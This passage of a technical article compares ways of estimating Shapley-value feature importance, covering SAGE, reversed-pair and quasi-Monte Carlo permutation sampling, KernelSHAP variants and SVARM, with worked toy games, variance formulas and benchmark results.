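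Additivity simplifies the derivation but isn't necessary. With independent features and an exact fit, the loss for any coalition S is σ² plus the variance that remains in the predictions once the features in S are known, and the background samples add 1/K of that variance. The factor differs between features when the model fits badly, or when features are correlated and the missing ones are filled in from the marginal distribution. If the model predicts x1 and the outcome is unrelated noise, the exact score is −1 and the expected estimate at K = 100 is −0.99. Cross-entropy loss has no equally simple formula, but it is convex, so noise in the averaged prediction raises it too.

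The factor is an average over possible background samples. Covert and colleagues used one fixed set of background rows for each dataset, so the error depends on how far those rows lie from the test data. For a model with a single normal feature and K = 100, the inflation averages 1% but exceeds 3.8% in one run out of 20, and the same error affects every order in the run.

A bug in xplainfi inflated importance scores because K was too small for just one coalition. One of its conditional samplers, which simulates rows with adversarial random forests, produced a single draw for the empty coalition and reused it everywhere, so K was effectively 1 for that coalition. On average, this raises the starting loss by the variance of the predictions, and the feature that enters first gets credit for removing the excess. Each feature enters first in 1/p of the orders, so even a useless feature gains importance.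 In a four-feature problem with the model f = 2x1 + x3, the predictions have variance 5, and a pure noise feature would score about 1.2 instead of 0. After fixing the bug, mlr-org reported in the package's change log that the scores of noise features were "substantially less inflated" for the same number of orders and samples.

Doubling K from 100 to 200 doubles the number of predictions and cuts the expected inflation from 1% to 0.5%. Using the extra predictions to double the number of orders instead lowers the standard error by 29% but leaves the inflation at 1%. By default, xplainfi stops once the largest standard error is below 1% of the gap between the largest and smallest scores, so with K = 100 the inflation of the top score is about as large as the precision target. A stricter target requires a larger K or subtracting an estimate of the inflation. Subtracting the inflation also matters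 for confidence intervals.

### Measured costs

Burk and colleagues timed xplainfi against other packages in 2026, on a simulated regression problem with 5, 10 and 20 features and 5,000 rows. They used only linear models, so that the timings would reflect the importance method and not the speed of the model. They also switched off early stopping to give the packages identical workloads. For the SAGE comparison they plot median times over 25 runs at K = 100. (The plot's caption gives 100 orders, though their list of settings stops at 50.)

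Burk and colleagues found xplainfi clearly faster than fippy, a Python package with the same permutation estimator. Running time usually grew with the number of features, but Covert and colleagues' own Python package, sage, became faster as features were added. Burk and colleagues attribute this to its different estimator, a regression on sampled coalitions, which probably converges sooner in larger problems. The permutation estimator needs nearly five times as many predictions with 20 features as with 5.

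These timings are a good guide to software overhead but of little use for estimating how long a slow model would take, since a linear model's predictions take almost no compute. The comparison also leaves out plain enumeration, which at five features would need 32 coalitions, compared with 501 for 100 orders.

In November 2026, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen published a study of how well six prediction methods recover the true importance of features in simulated problems with 10 and 50 features. Two of the six were tabular foundation models, pretrained networks that take the training rows as input instead of fitting their weights to them. They computed SAGE only for the 10-feature problems because 50 features were "too costly," though they computed the other importance scores for both sizes.

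The settings show why, even though the authors had already limited the computation. They computed SAGE on 128 of the 2,000 evaluation rows, with 64 fill-ins per row. A run with ten features and the minimum of 128 orders takes roughly 10 million predictions. The study ran six prediction methods on 24 ten-feature scenarios, with 50 repetitions of each, which makes 7,200 runs and about 70 billion predictions. The same design with 50 features would have added about 370 billion.

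As a result, their evidence on SAGE comes only from problems where enumeration would have needed slightly fewer model evaluations than sampling. It doesn't cover larger problems, where sampling is the only option.

### Refitting for every coalition

Some Shapley scores refit the model for each coalition instead of filling in absent features. This needs no background samples, but each coalition requires a training run. An early example, Shapley Net Effects, fits a linear model to every combination of features, which Covert and colleagues say is often impractical. Burk and colleagues make a similar point about SPVIM, a score in the R package vimp that refits for each coalition and uses a regression-based estimator to limit the number of coalitions.

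The neural network in Burk and colleagues' benchmark trains on about 3,333 rows for up to 500 epochs, or passes through the training data. Refitting it once therefore takes up to 1.7 million row passes, each with a backward step to update the weights, while evaluating one coalition by filling in takes 166,700 plain predictions. The difference is larger for stochastic learners, because Burk and colleagues recommend refitting them several times to get stable scores. But refitting a linear model with four features can take fewer multiplications than making 166,700 predictions.

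Tuning multiplies the number of fits. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen chose the settings of their boosted trees by trying ten configurations with five-fold cross-validation, which takes 50 fits. Repeating that for every non-empty coalition of ten features would take over 51,000 fits. They refit the model for two simpler scores, one that trains on a single feature and one that leaves a single feature out, but not for SAGE. To save time, they tuned once on all the features and reused the settings. With 50 features and 200 training rows, they also left out 20 pure-noise features.

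The reused settings may have distorted the results. In one set of simulations, no feature had any predictive value alone, so the correct single-feature scores were all zero. The absolute scores summed to between 1.7 and 6.5 times the variance of the outcome for the boosted trees, and to about 0.07 and 0.32 times the variance for the two foundation models. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen say that some of the difference could be because the single-feature models used the number of trees chosen for the full feature set, which encourages overfitting.

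Covert and colleagues tested how well SAGE scores from a single fitted model predict the performance of models retrained on subsets of the features. They retrained a model on each of 5,000 random subsets for each of four datasets, and 1,500 for MNIST, then correlated the models' performance with the sum of their features' SAGE scores. The correlation was above 0.95 for the three datasets with 12 to 20 features, 0.86 for a cancer dataset with 50 genes, and 0.49 for MNIST.

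Permutation feature importance used a small fraction of the model evaluations that SAGE did, yet came within 0.003 of it on all five datasets and was slightly ahead on one. In a different test, Covert and colleagues retrained MNIST models on only the highest-ranked pixels, and the pixels SAGE chose gave the most accurate models.

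## Choosing permutations to lower the variance

With independent orders, halving the error takes four times as many orders. Part of the error comes from uneven draws. In a run of 20 orders, one feature may land in the first half 14 times and another only 5 times, though each should be there about 10 times. A program can remove some of this imbalance, without extra model evaluations, by choosing orders that compensate for one another.

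### Reversed pairs

The simplest way to lower the variance is to use each random order twice, once forwards and once backwards. A feature that enters early in the first pass enters late in the second, and the average of its two contributions counts as one observation. The reverse of a random order is also equally likely to be any order, so the estimate stays unbiased. Statisticians call this antithetic or paired sampling.

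In the three-feature game, where features 1 and 2 are worth 4 and 2 alone and 10 together, a single pair gives the exact scores:

| Order | Credit to 1 | Credit to 2 | Credit to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 6 | 4 | 0 |

The other two possible pairs give the same averages. Features 1 and 2 earn a joint bonus of 4, which goes to whichever of them enters later. Reversing the order gives the bonus to the other feature, so each averages half of it.

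Any value function is a sum of terms, one for each feature alone and one for each group of features. A group's term is the extra value that appears only when the whole group is present, so the last member to enter collects all of it. In a random order, each of the k members is equally likely to be last, so the Shapley value gives each of them 1/k of the term. Jansma (2026) uses this argument in *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* to prove that two methods climate scientists had developed for dividing a change among its causes always agree, because both compute Shapley values.

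When a permutation is paired with its reverse, each feature receives its own main effect in both orders, and each two-way interaction goes to one of its features in the first order and to the other in the second. If the game has no interactions among three or more features, averaging the pair therefore gives every feature exactly its Shapley value, whichever permutation was drawn. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) prove this result in *Shapley Values*. The documentation of SHAP's permutation explainer had already stated it, but they could find no published proof. With 50 features, computing the exact values for such a game takes 100 coalition evaluations.

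The result also holds for parts of a game. If some features interact only with each other, and only two at a time, one pair gives their exact scores however complicated the rest of the game is. Mayer and Wüthrich check this on a game with five features, where one pair gives the first two features their exact scores, −0.82 and −0.18. The other three interact in a more complicated way, and the pair's errors on their scores are −0.44, 0.88 and −0.44.

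### Games where one pair is not enough

Those errors have the pattern of a three-way interaction. When three features share a term, the first order gives it to the last of the three to enter, and the reversed order gives it to the one that had entered first. The middle feature gets nothing, although its fair share is a third. Two small games show how much this matters. A coalition is worth 1 in the first game only if it contains all three features, and in the second if it contains at least two. By symmetry, every exact score in both games is 1/3.

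| Reversed pair | Average credits if all three are needed | Average credits if any two suffice |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 and 3, 2, 1 | 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1, 3, 2 and 2, 3, 1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 2, 1, 3 and 3, 1, 2 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |

Whether all three features are needed or any two suffice, a single random order gives each feature a credit of 1 a third of the time and 0 otherwise. This credit has a variance of 2/9, so the average over two independent orders has a variance of 1/9. When all three features are needed, averaging over an order and its reverse gives a variance of 1/18, half that of two independent orders. When any two suffice, the second feature to enter gets all the credit and is still second when the order is reversed. The reversed order therefore gives the same credits as the first, and the variance stays at 2/9, twice that of two independent orders.

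The general formula depends on the covariance γ between a feature's contribution in a random order and its contribution in the reversed one:

variance of one pair's average = (σ² + γ) / 2

The average over two independent orders has variance σ²/2, so pairing lowers the variance when γ is negative and raises it when γ is positive. Here γ is −1/9 in the first game and 2/9 in the second. Pairing can reduce the variance to zero, as in the toy game, and can at most double it. *Shift-Invariant Attribute Scoring for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks via Shapley Value* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses reversed pairs to score a network's neurons and describes the paired estimator as having lower variance, but the second game shows that this isn't guaranteed.

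Pairing each permutation with its reverse doubles the variance, compared with drawing the same number of independent permutations, when the values of a coalition and its complement always add up to v(all). The reversed order passes through those complements, so each feature receives the same credit again. Majority voting has this property except when there are ties, because exactly one of a coalition and its complement wins. Ties aside, reversed orders would have added nothing to Mann and Shapley's sampling of the Electoral College.

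In feature importance games, a feature's gain usually depends on how early it enters the order. The gain tends to shrink with later entry if features overlap and to grow if they complement each other. In both cases, pairing an order with its reverse balances an early position against a late one. *Efficient Shapley Performance Attribution for Least-Squares Regression* (Bell, Devanathan and Boyd, 2023) gives an example with three correlated features, where the value of a coalition is the R² of a linear regression refitted on those features. The contributions it lists imply that the first feature's estimate has a variance of 0.077 after two independent orders and 0.011 after one reversed pair. One pair can still rank features in the wrong order. The order 1, 2, 3 and its reverse give the first two features scores of 0.52 and 0.62, while their exact scores are 0.59 and 0.47.

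### What reversal does for SAGE

The exactness result depends on the interactions in the value function, and in SAGE the loss creates some of these. If an additive model's missing features are filled in marginally, with the same background rows for every coalition, its averaged prediction is a constant plus one term for each known feature. Squaring the error multiplies these terms in pairs, so the value function has no interactions above two-way. One reversed pair therefore gives the exact SAGE scores of any additive model on a fixed test set under squared error, even if the features are correlated.

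If the model contains two-way interactions, squaring the error can produce four-way ones, and a pair of permutations is no longer exact in general. Cross-entropy loss can produce interactions of any order, even when the model is additive.

In the algorithm of Covert and colleagues, each order uses one random row, and reusing that row for the reversed order can increase the variance. In the earlier example f = 2x1 + x2, two independent passes, each with its own row and order, give x1's estimate a variance of 20. Running an order and its reverse on the same row removes the variation due to the order, but the variance rises to 36 because the average includes only one row. If the reversed order gets a fresh row, the variance stays at 20.

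The gain from reversal is small even in a model where the order matters. For f = x1·x2, a reversed pair on two different rows has a variance of 2, compared with 2.125 for two independent passes. Reversal helps much more when each order is run on the whole test set, or when explaining a single prediction, because the order is then the main source of variance.

### Balancing the positions

Reversal fails in the game where any two features suffice because it never moves the middle feature. A program can avoid this by having each feature enter equally often in every position. This is called stratified sampling, which means dividing the possible draws into groups, or strata, sampling each group separately and combining the results.

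A feature's Shapley value is the average of its mean contributions at the p positions, so a program can treat each position as a stratum. Across random orders, a feature's contribution varies both because its position changes and because different features can come before it at the same position. Stratifying by position removes the first kind of variation. In the toy game, feature 1's contribution has a variance of 4, of which 8/3 comes from differences between its mean contributions at the three positions (4, 6 and 8), so stratifying leaves a third of the variance.

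One way to do this with complete orders is to rotate them. Rotating the order 1, 2, 3 gives 2, 3, 1 and 3, 1, 2, so each feature takes each position once. In both test games above, a contribution depends only on position, so these three orders give the exact scores. In the toy game they give 5.33, 4.67 and 0 instead of 6, 4 and 0, so rotation does worse there than a reversed pair. The three rotations and their reversals cover all six orders.

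Position in the permutation can explain much of the variance when contributions shrink steadily as coalitions grow. Tamine and colleagues find this pattern in pooled datasets, where the gain from adding one owner's data to those of k others is roughly proportional to 1/k once k is large.

Mitchell and colleagues tested the version of stratification from a 2017 paper by Javier Castro and coauthors. It treats every combination of a feature and a position as a separate stratum, which allows more draws where contributions vary more. The method needs at least 2p² marginal contributions for p features, or nearly 23,000 for a dataset with 107 features, so Mitchell and colleagues left it out of the tests on their two largest tabular datasets.

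### Spreading orders evenly

Reversal and rotation each balance one aspect of the sample, while quasi-Monte Carlo methods are designed to spread the whole set of draws evenly. Even spread is easy to define for points in a square, but for permutations it requires a measure of how similar two orders are.

In the 2022 journal version of their paper, Mitchell and colleagues base this measure on the share of feature pairs that two orders arrange differently. The orders 1, 2, 3 and 1, 3, 2 disagree on one pair out of three, while an order and its reverse disagree on all of them. The similarity is e^(−4 × share), which is 1 for identical orders, about 0.14 for orders that disagree on half of the pairs, and 0.02 for reversed ones. The unevenness of a sample, or its discrepancy, is then the square root of

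average similarity within the sample − average similarity between random orders

The average within the sample includes each order's similarity to itself. The error of an estimated Shapley value is at most the discrepancy times a number that measures how irregularly the feature's contribution changes from order to order. That number depends on the game and is unknown in practice, so the discrepancy is useful mainly for comparing samples.

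Kernel herding lowers the discrepancy directly by adding one order at a time. For each new order, the experiments drew 25 random candidates and kept the one least similar to the orders already in the sample. Sequential Bayesian quadrature is similar but gives the orders unequal weights. Both methods become slow for large samples because they compare each new order with all the previous ones. Herding took 242 seconds to choose 1,000 orders of 200 features.

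The other two methods choose orders by placing points on a sphere. Each point is a list of p numbers, one for each feature, that add up to zero and are scaled to a fixed Euclidean length. Sorting the features from the smallest number to the largest gives an order. For example, before scaling, the list 0.3, −0.8, 0.5 gives the order 2, 1, 3, and its opposite, −0.3, 0.8, −0.5, gives the reversed order 3, 1, 2. Scaling doesn't change the order. Uniformly random points on the sphere give uniformly random orders, and points far apart tend to give very different orders.

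For p features, orthogonal spherical codes use p − 1 random directions at right angles, plus the opposite of each. Each direction gives one feature order, so 50 features give 98 orders in 49 reversed pairs. Orders from different reversed pairs differ in how they order roughly half of the feature pairs, so the batch contains no near-duplicates.

Sobol permutations start from a Sobol sequence, a fixed list of points that fills a cube more evenly than random points do. The method maps these points onto a sphere without distorting areas, then sorts each point's coordinates to get an order. Choosing orders by either spherical method takes time proportional to the number of orders.

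### What the experiments found

Mitchell and colleagues tested the methods on explanations of single predictions. They trained boosted trees on six tabular datasets with 8 to 107 features, explained ten rows of each using 100 background rows, and repeated each run 25 times. They computed the exact scores with a tree-specific algorithm, so they could measure the mean squared error directly.

They began with the existing methods. Reversed pairs had the lowest error on every dataset, ahead of independent orders, stratification and a method that samples coalitions with varying inclusion probabilities. They then used reversed pairs as the baseline for the new methods:

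- Herding and Bayesian quadrature did well on the datasets with 8 and 10 features but did worse than reversed pairs on those with 90 and 107.
- Sobol permutations did worse than reversed pairs on four of the six datasets.
- Orthogonal codes performed about the same as reversed pairs for small samples and better on all six datasets as the samples grew.

The results for small neural networks on the same data were similar.

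The results were different when Mitchell and colleagues explained the top prediction of ResNet50, an image classifier, for eight photographs. They divided each photograph into 256 tiles and blacked out the absent ones. With 100 orders per explanation, Sobol permutations had the lowest error on all eight images, while the other new methods were not clearly better than reversed pairs. Exact scores were not available, so they measured error against the average over 25 runs. Each explanation took 25,700 model evaluations and about 40 seconds, including 0.05 seconds to choose the Sobol permutations.

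Low discrepancy didn't reliably predict low error. For 1,000 orders of 10 features, the discrepancy was 0.013 with herding, 0.018 with Sobol permutations, 0.022 with orthogonal codes and 0.027 with reversed pairs. Yet reversed pairs usually had lower error than Sobol permutations on the tree models. This is probably because discrepancy limits the error for the worst possible game, while reversed pairs cancel the error from all two-way interactions, which may make up most of a tree model on tabular data.

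Later work has mostly made the Sobol approach simpler and faster. Bell and colleagues sort the coordinates of each Sobol point directly and found that this did as well as the spherical mapping. Their method also estimated scores more accurately than independent orders for the same number of regressions. Their tests are closer to SAGE than the single-prediction tests are, because each order covers the whole test set, but Bell and colleagues refit the model for each coalition.

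*Sensitivity Analysis on Policy-Augmented Graphical Hybrid Models with Shapley Value Estimation* (2024), a paper on biomanufacturing, keeps the sphere but uses a faster mapping. For 1,000 permutations, the earlier mapping took 3.2 seconds with 20 features and 13.9 seconds with 40, whereas the new mapping's time grows only in proportion to the number of features. The two mappings had nearly the same discrepancy with 10 or more features. The new method also adds the reverse of every Sobol permutation, which combines even spacing with the cancellation of two-way interactions.

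Jansma's experiment with FaIR, a simplified climate model, is the clearest recent test of reversal alone. It divides the warming above 2°C that the model projects by 2100 among 14 causes, such as carbon dioxide, methane and aerosols. The exact scores took 16,384 model runs and add up to 141 degree-years, a unit that combines the size of the overshoot with its duration. The largest error among the 14 scores was typically 4.76 degree-years with 25 independent orders and 0.52 with 50 orders in reversed pairs.

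Twice as many independent orders would have lowered the error only to about 3.4, so the pairing itself lowers the error by a factor of about 6.5. The factor is the same at 10,000 orders, where the error is 0.253 with independent orders and 0.039 with paired ones. Independent sampling would need about 42 times as many orders to match the paired error. By 10,000 orders, however, the sampling had used a median of 15,956 distinct model runs, only 428 fewer than the exact answer requires.

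### Standard errors for dependent orders

The usual standard error, σ/√m, assumes m independent draws, which none of the schemes above provides. In the game where all three features are needed, 100 orders in reversed pairs have a true standard error of 0.033, but the formula gives 0.047. In the game where any two suffice, the true standard error is 0.067, and the formula again gives 0.047. In the toy game, the formula gives 0.2 although the scores are already exact.

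The remedy is to average the contributions within each dependent group and treat each average as one observation. For reversed pairs, the standard error is the standard deviation of the pair averages divided by the square root of the number of pairs. Mayer and Wüthrich compared this formula with the spread of repeated simulations for games with 4 and 10 features and found close agreement. They used at least 256 pairs, so the comparison is weak evidence of the formula's accuracy with only five pairs.

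Larger groups leave fewer observations for the same number of orders:

| Scheme | One independent observation | Orders it takes with 50 features |
|---|---|---|
| Independent orders | one order | 1 |
| Reversed pairs | one pair | 2 |
| Rotations | all rotations of one random order | 50 |
| Orthogonal codes | one batch of directions and their opposites | 98 |
| Kernel herding, Sobol permutations | the whole run | all of them |

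If a program stratifies by drawing separately at each position, it can estimate the variance within each of the p strata. It then divides each variance by that stratum's number of draws, adds the results, and divides the sum by p² to get the squared standard error. This requires at least two draws per stratum.

Estimating the standard error with herding or Sobol permutations requires several complete runs with different random seeds. The spread between the runs' estimates gives the standard error. A plain Sobol sequence is the same every time, so the program must also randomize it for each run. Splitting a fixed budget into several shorter runs makes the permutations somewhat less evenly spaced.

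With 50 features and a budget of 100 orders, orthogonal codes provide only one full batch, so their error cannot be estimated, while reversed pairs provide 50 observations from which to estimate it. This is a strong reason to choose reversed pairs when precision must be reported, even if orthogonal codes might be slightly more accurate.

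## Sampling coalitions directly and fitting a regression

The main alternative to sampling orders draws coalitions one at a time, evaluates them, and fits a regression that estimates all the scores together. Sampling orders uses each coalition's value for the scores of only two features, while the regression uses it for every feature, because each feature is either in the coalition or missing from it.

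### Shapley values as regression coefficients

Suppose we approximate a coalition's value by giving each feature a fixed number β_j and adding up the numbers of the features present:

v(S) ≈ v(none) + Σ (over all j in S) β_j

If the features interact, no set of numbers fits every coalition. We can still look for the numbers that make the weighted sum of squared errors as small as possible. Those numbers are the Shapley values if a coalition of s features has the weight

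w(S) = (p − 1) / ( N_s · s · (p − s) )

where N_s is the number of coalitions of size s. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full coalition, which means that the fit has to be exact there. The numbers therefore must add up to v(all) − v(none), which is the efficiency property.

In the three-feature game, the six coalitions in between all have the same weight. Here is how the Shapley values 6, 4 and 0 fit them:

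| Coalition | Value v | Sum of its features' scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 1, 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 2, 3 | 2 | 4 |

The squared errors add up to 16, and no other three numbers that sum to 10 give a smaller total. The fit is too high for coalitions that contain only one of features 1 and 2, because the score of each of these features includes half of their joint bonus.

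In 2017, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee turned this into KernelSHAP, an estimator for explaining single predictions. It draws coalitions with probabilities proportional to w(S), evaluates them, and solves the least-squares problem on the sample, with the same constraint on the sum. Every sampled coalition counts equally in the fit because the draws already reflect the weights.

### The original KernelSHAP and an unbiased version

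The least-squares solution depends on two averages over coalitions. The first records how often each pair of features appears together, and the second records the values of the coalitions that contain each feature. KernelSHAP estimates both from the same sample. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, point out that the first average doesn't depend on the game. Each feature is in a sampled coalition with probability 1/2, and a short formula gives the probability that two features appear together. Their alternative uses these exact probabilities and estimates only the second average. They prove that this version is unbiased and that its variance falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of sampled coalitions. They could prove only that the original converges to the right scores.

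Replacing the estimate in the regression with its exact value makes the results much worse. Covert and Lee explained one prediction from a census income dataset 250 times with each version. Nearly all of the error was variance in both cases, but the original had virtually no bias and far less variance than the exact version.

The reason can be seen in a game without interactions, where KernelSHAP returns the exact scores as soon as the sampled coalitions are varied enough to determine a unique solution, as Liu, Parilina and Zhao (2026) prove in *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. If feature 1 happens to appear in 60% of the sampled coalitions, the regression accounts for this, whereas the unbiased version assumes 50% and attributes the effect of the extra appearances to feature 1.

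### Complementary pairs

Covert and Lee also tried evaluating each sampled coalition together with its complement, the coalition of all the features it leaves out. They counted how many samples each estimator needed for the same accuracy, explaining 100 predictions on each of four datasets. The table gives multiples of the best estimator's count:

| Estimator | Census income | Bank marketing | German credit | Breast cancer |
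|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 381 | 176 | 17,437 | 90 |
| Unbiased, paired | 129 | 91 | 422 | 40 |
| Original | 12.7 | 7.4 | 13.7 | 2.5 |
| Original, paired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Pairing made the original KernelSHAP about nine times faster on average. Later work explained why. Mayer and Wüthrich showed that paired KernelSHAP is exact when a game has no interactions among three or more features. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) then proved that, in any game, paired KernelSHAP gives exactly the same estimates as a larger regression that includes a term for every pair of features.

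This result is the counterpart of the one for reversed orders in the previous section. An order and its reverse pass through p − 1 complementary pairs of coalitions, and the regression also needs at least p − 1 different pairs. For a game with only two-way interactions, paired KernelSHAP therefore needs at least as many evaluations as one order and its reverse, and randomly drawn pairs may need a few more because some are redundant.

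The three-feature game is small enough to work out the standard errors for feature 1, whose exact score is 6. These are the values after 100 evaluations, not counting the empty and full coalitions (the figure for the original KernelSHAP without pairs is a large-sample approximation):

| Estimator | Independent draws | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased KernelSHAP | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| Original KernelSHAP | 0.26 | 0 |
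| Random orders | 0.28 | 0 |

Pairing coalitions is also safer than reversing orders. *Adalina* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) shows that for unbiased estimators of this kind, pairing lowers the mean squared error whenever the product of v(S) and the complement's value is positive on average. A well-fitted model's values under SAGE are mostly positive, so this condition should usually hold. In the game where any two of three features suffice, the product is always zero and pairing coalitions leaves the error unchanged, while reversing orders doubled the variance.

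### Kernel SAGE

For SAGE, a single v(S) is an average loss over a whole dataset, so each point in the regression takes a lot of computation. Covert and Lee's kernel SAGE instead draws one random row for each sampled coalition and uses the loss on that row, which is noisy but correct on average. Only v(none) and v(all) still need the whole dataset.

They tested it on a breast cancer dataset with 100 genes as features. The version that computed each v(S) over the dataset was too slow to run to convergence, and the one-row version with complementary pairs was the fastest. The unbiased form was slightly faster than the original here, unlike for single predictions. The reason is probably noise between rows, which using the sampled frequencies of the features does not reduce.

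Covert and Lee left a detailed comparison with sampling orders to later work. For a simple model we can calculate one. Take 50 independent normal features, an additive model that fits perfectly apart from noise in the outcome, squared error and a large K. Let half of the outcome's variance be noise. Each important feature has a score of 1, and the budget is 50,000 evaluations, which is 1,000 orders with one row each or 50,000 coalitions with one row each. The standard errors for an important feature are roughly:

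| Features that matter | Random orders | Kernel SAGE, original form without pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 | 0.55 | 1.43 |
| 5 of 50 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

Sampling orders is much better when all the features matter. Each contribution compares two losses on the same row, so much of what makes that row hard to predict cancels out. This doesn't happen in kernel SAGE, which uses a different row for every coalition. Pairing coalitions on the same row lowers the 1.43 to about 1.08. When only five features matter, kernel SAGE is slightly better because an order uses nine tenths of its evaluations on features that change nothing. However, sampling orders gives the 45 useless features scores of exactly 0, while kernel SAGE gives them errors about as large as those of the important features.

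### Which coalition sizes to sample

KernelSHAP's regression gives the most weight to very small and very large coalitions. Sampling coalitions in proportion to these weights matches the definition of the regression, but it isn't necessarily the best way to sample. A program can draw coalitions from another distribution and correct for the difference by reweighting the regression.

In 2025, Christopher Musco and R. Teal Witter proposed drawing coalitions in proportion to their leverage scores. In a regression, the leverage of a data point measures how much its own value affects the fit at that point. They showed that a coalition of size s has leverage 1/N_s, where N_s is the number of coalitions of that size, so each size from 1 to p − 1 gets the same total probability. A random order visits each of these sizes exactly once, so both methods spread their evaluations evenly over sizes.

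Li and colleagues derive a third distribution, which minimizes the worst-case number of evaluations for their own estimator. Its probabilities are proportional to 1/√(s(p − s)) and fall between the other two. With 50 features the shares are:

| Coalition sizes | KernelSHAP | Leverage scores | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 49 | 22.8% | 4.1% | 10.5% |
| 20 to 30 | 10.0% | 22.4% | 16.3% |

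KernelSHAP's distribution has the drawback of repeating coalitions. With 50 features, there are only 50 coalitions of size 1 and 50 of size 49, so about 140 of its first 1,000 draws repeat an earlier coalition, compared with fewer than 10 under leverage scores. Repeats waste draws when v is computed exactly, but not in kernel SAGE, where each draw comes with a new row. In *RelShap*, Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026) use the repetition to save model calls by grouping coalitions that database rules make equivalent. They expect the largest savings for KernelSHAP when those rules involve few features.

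Musco and Witter's sampling comes with a guarantee, which Fumagalli and colleagues restate. Choose a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. If the number of sampled coalitions is at least a certain constant times

p · log(p/δ) + p / (ε·δ)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the weighted squared error of the fitted regression is at most 1 + ε times the smallest possible. The required number grows only slightly faster than the number of features.

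The guarantee on the fit also limits the error of the scores. If the weights are scaled so that a coalition of one feature has weight 1, and R is the smallest possible weighted squared error, then the squared errors of the p scores add up to at most ε·R/(p − 1). In the three-feature game R is 16, so a tolerance of 0.1 limits this total to 0.8. The closer a game is to additive, the smaller R is and the more accurate the scores are.

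The formula's weak point is its dependence on the failure probability δ, since reducing δ from 5% to 1% multiplies the second term by five. In practice R is also unknown, so a user can't use the guarantee to work out how accurate a particular run was.

### Adding interactions to the regression

If a game is far from additive, a richer regression can fit it better. PolySHAP, the method of Fumagalli and colleagues, adds terms for groups of features, and each term contributes only when the whole group is present. After fitting, it divides each group's coefficient equally among the group's members. In the three-feature game, the fit gives 4 for feature 1, 2 for feature 2 and 4 for the pair, so feature 1 scores 4 + 2 = 6 and feature 2 scores 2 + 2 = 4.

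PolySHAP's estimates converge to the exact Shapley values whatever groups the user includes, because the evaluations eventually cover all 2^p coalitions. The leverage guarantee also holds, with p replaced by the number of terms. With 50 features, a regression with all pairs has 1,275 terms, and adding all triples brings it to 20,875. The regression needs more evaluations than terms, so most budgets are too small to include all triples. Including all pairs is unnecessary because paired KernelSHAP gives the same answer with 50 coefficients. PolySHAP is therefore most useful with a moderate number of features, or when the user has reason to include a few specific larger groups.

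### Averaging coalition values without a regression

Kolpaczki, Bengs and colleagues, in *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions*, reuse each evaluation in a different way. A Shapley value is an average difference, which is the same as the difference between two averages:

φ_j = (weighted average of v over coalitions with j) − (weighted average of v over coalitions without j)

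For feature 1 in the toy game, the two averages are 7 and 1. Their algorithm, SVARM, alternates between two distributions of coalitions. A coalition from one distribution updates the "with" average of every feature it contains, and a coalition from the other updates the "without" average of every feature it lacks. The authors prove that the estimates are unbiased and that the variance of each is at most

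2·H_p / (T − 2p) · (σ₊² + σ₋²)

Here T is the number of evaluations, H_p = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/p, and σ₊² and σ₋² are the variances of the coalition values behind the two averages. For a fixed T, the first factor grows like log p, while the corresponding factor for random orders grows like p.

However, SVARM's bound scales with the variance of coalition values, while the bound for orders scales with the variance of marginal contributions, which is often much smaller. If each of 50 features adds exactly 1 to any coalition, a single order gives every score exactly. SVARM's bound still allows a standard error of about 0.87 after 5,000 evaluations, because coalition values range from 0 to 50. Stratified SVARM, also from Kolpaczki and colleagues, keeps separate averages for each coalition size. This removes the problem in this example, since all coalitions of one size have the same value, and lets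 each evaluation update the estimates for every feature.

Adalina, from Li and colleagues, aims at problems with so many players that even a p × p table is too large to store. For 100,000 training examples, such a table would take 80 gigabytes. Their basic estimator is unbiased and needs memory proportional to p. If no coalition's value exceeds C in absolute size, then

4·p·D·C² / ε² · log(2/δ)

evaluations are enough to keep the combined error of all the scores (the square root of the summed squared errors) below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. D is about 7.4 for 50 features and never exceeds 10. Because δ appears inside a logarithm, going from a 5% to a 1% failure probability takes only 44% more evaluations, compared with up to five times as many under the leverage guarantee. The bound is still large: for C = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it comes to about 550,000 evaluations with 50 features.

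The actual error depends on the average of v(S)² over the sampled coalitions, and Adalina reduces that average as it runs. It subtracts from v a second game whose Shapley values are all zero, chosen to bring v's values closer to zero. In the toy game, subtracting 4 from the six middle coalitions leaves the scores unchanged but cuts the per-evaluation variance of feature 1's estimate from 26 to 5, compared with 8 for random orders.

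### Comparisons at equal numbers of evaluations

Worst-case bounds favor the coalition methods, but typical importance games are much smoother than the worst case. The best evidence comes from experiments that give each method the same number of evaluations and compare its estimates with the exact Shapley values.

Ziliaskopoulos, Vinel and Smith (2026), in *Decision-Value Attribution in Predict-then-Optimize Systems*, ran such a test with eight groups of features. A model predicts emergency calls in 45 zones of Manhattan, and an optimizer uses the predictions to choose where ambulances wait. A coalition's value is the share of actual demand that the resulting plan covers. They computed exact scores for 100 hours from all 256 coalitions, then ran each estimator 50 times at five budgets. The error in the table is the average absolute error as a fraction of the average absolute score. Rank agreement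 is Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings.

| Estimator and budget | Evaluations per hour | Error | Rank agreement | Top feature correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel, 16 coalitions | 18 | 1.44 | 0.75 | 76% |
| Kernel, 64 coalitions | 66 | 0.66 | 0.89 | 92% |
| 16 orders | 83 | 0.47 | 0.93 | 96% |
| Kernel, 128 coalitions | 130 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 100% |
| 32 orders | 131 | 0.34 | 0.94 | 100% |
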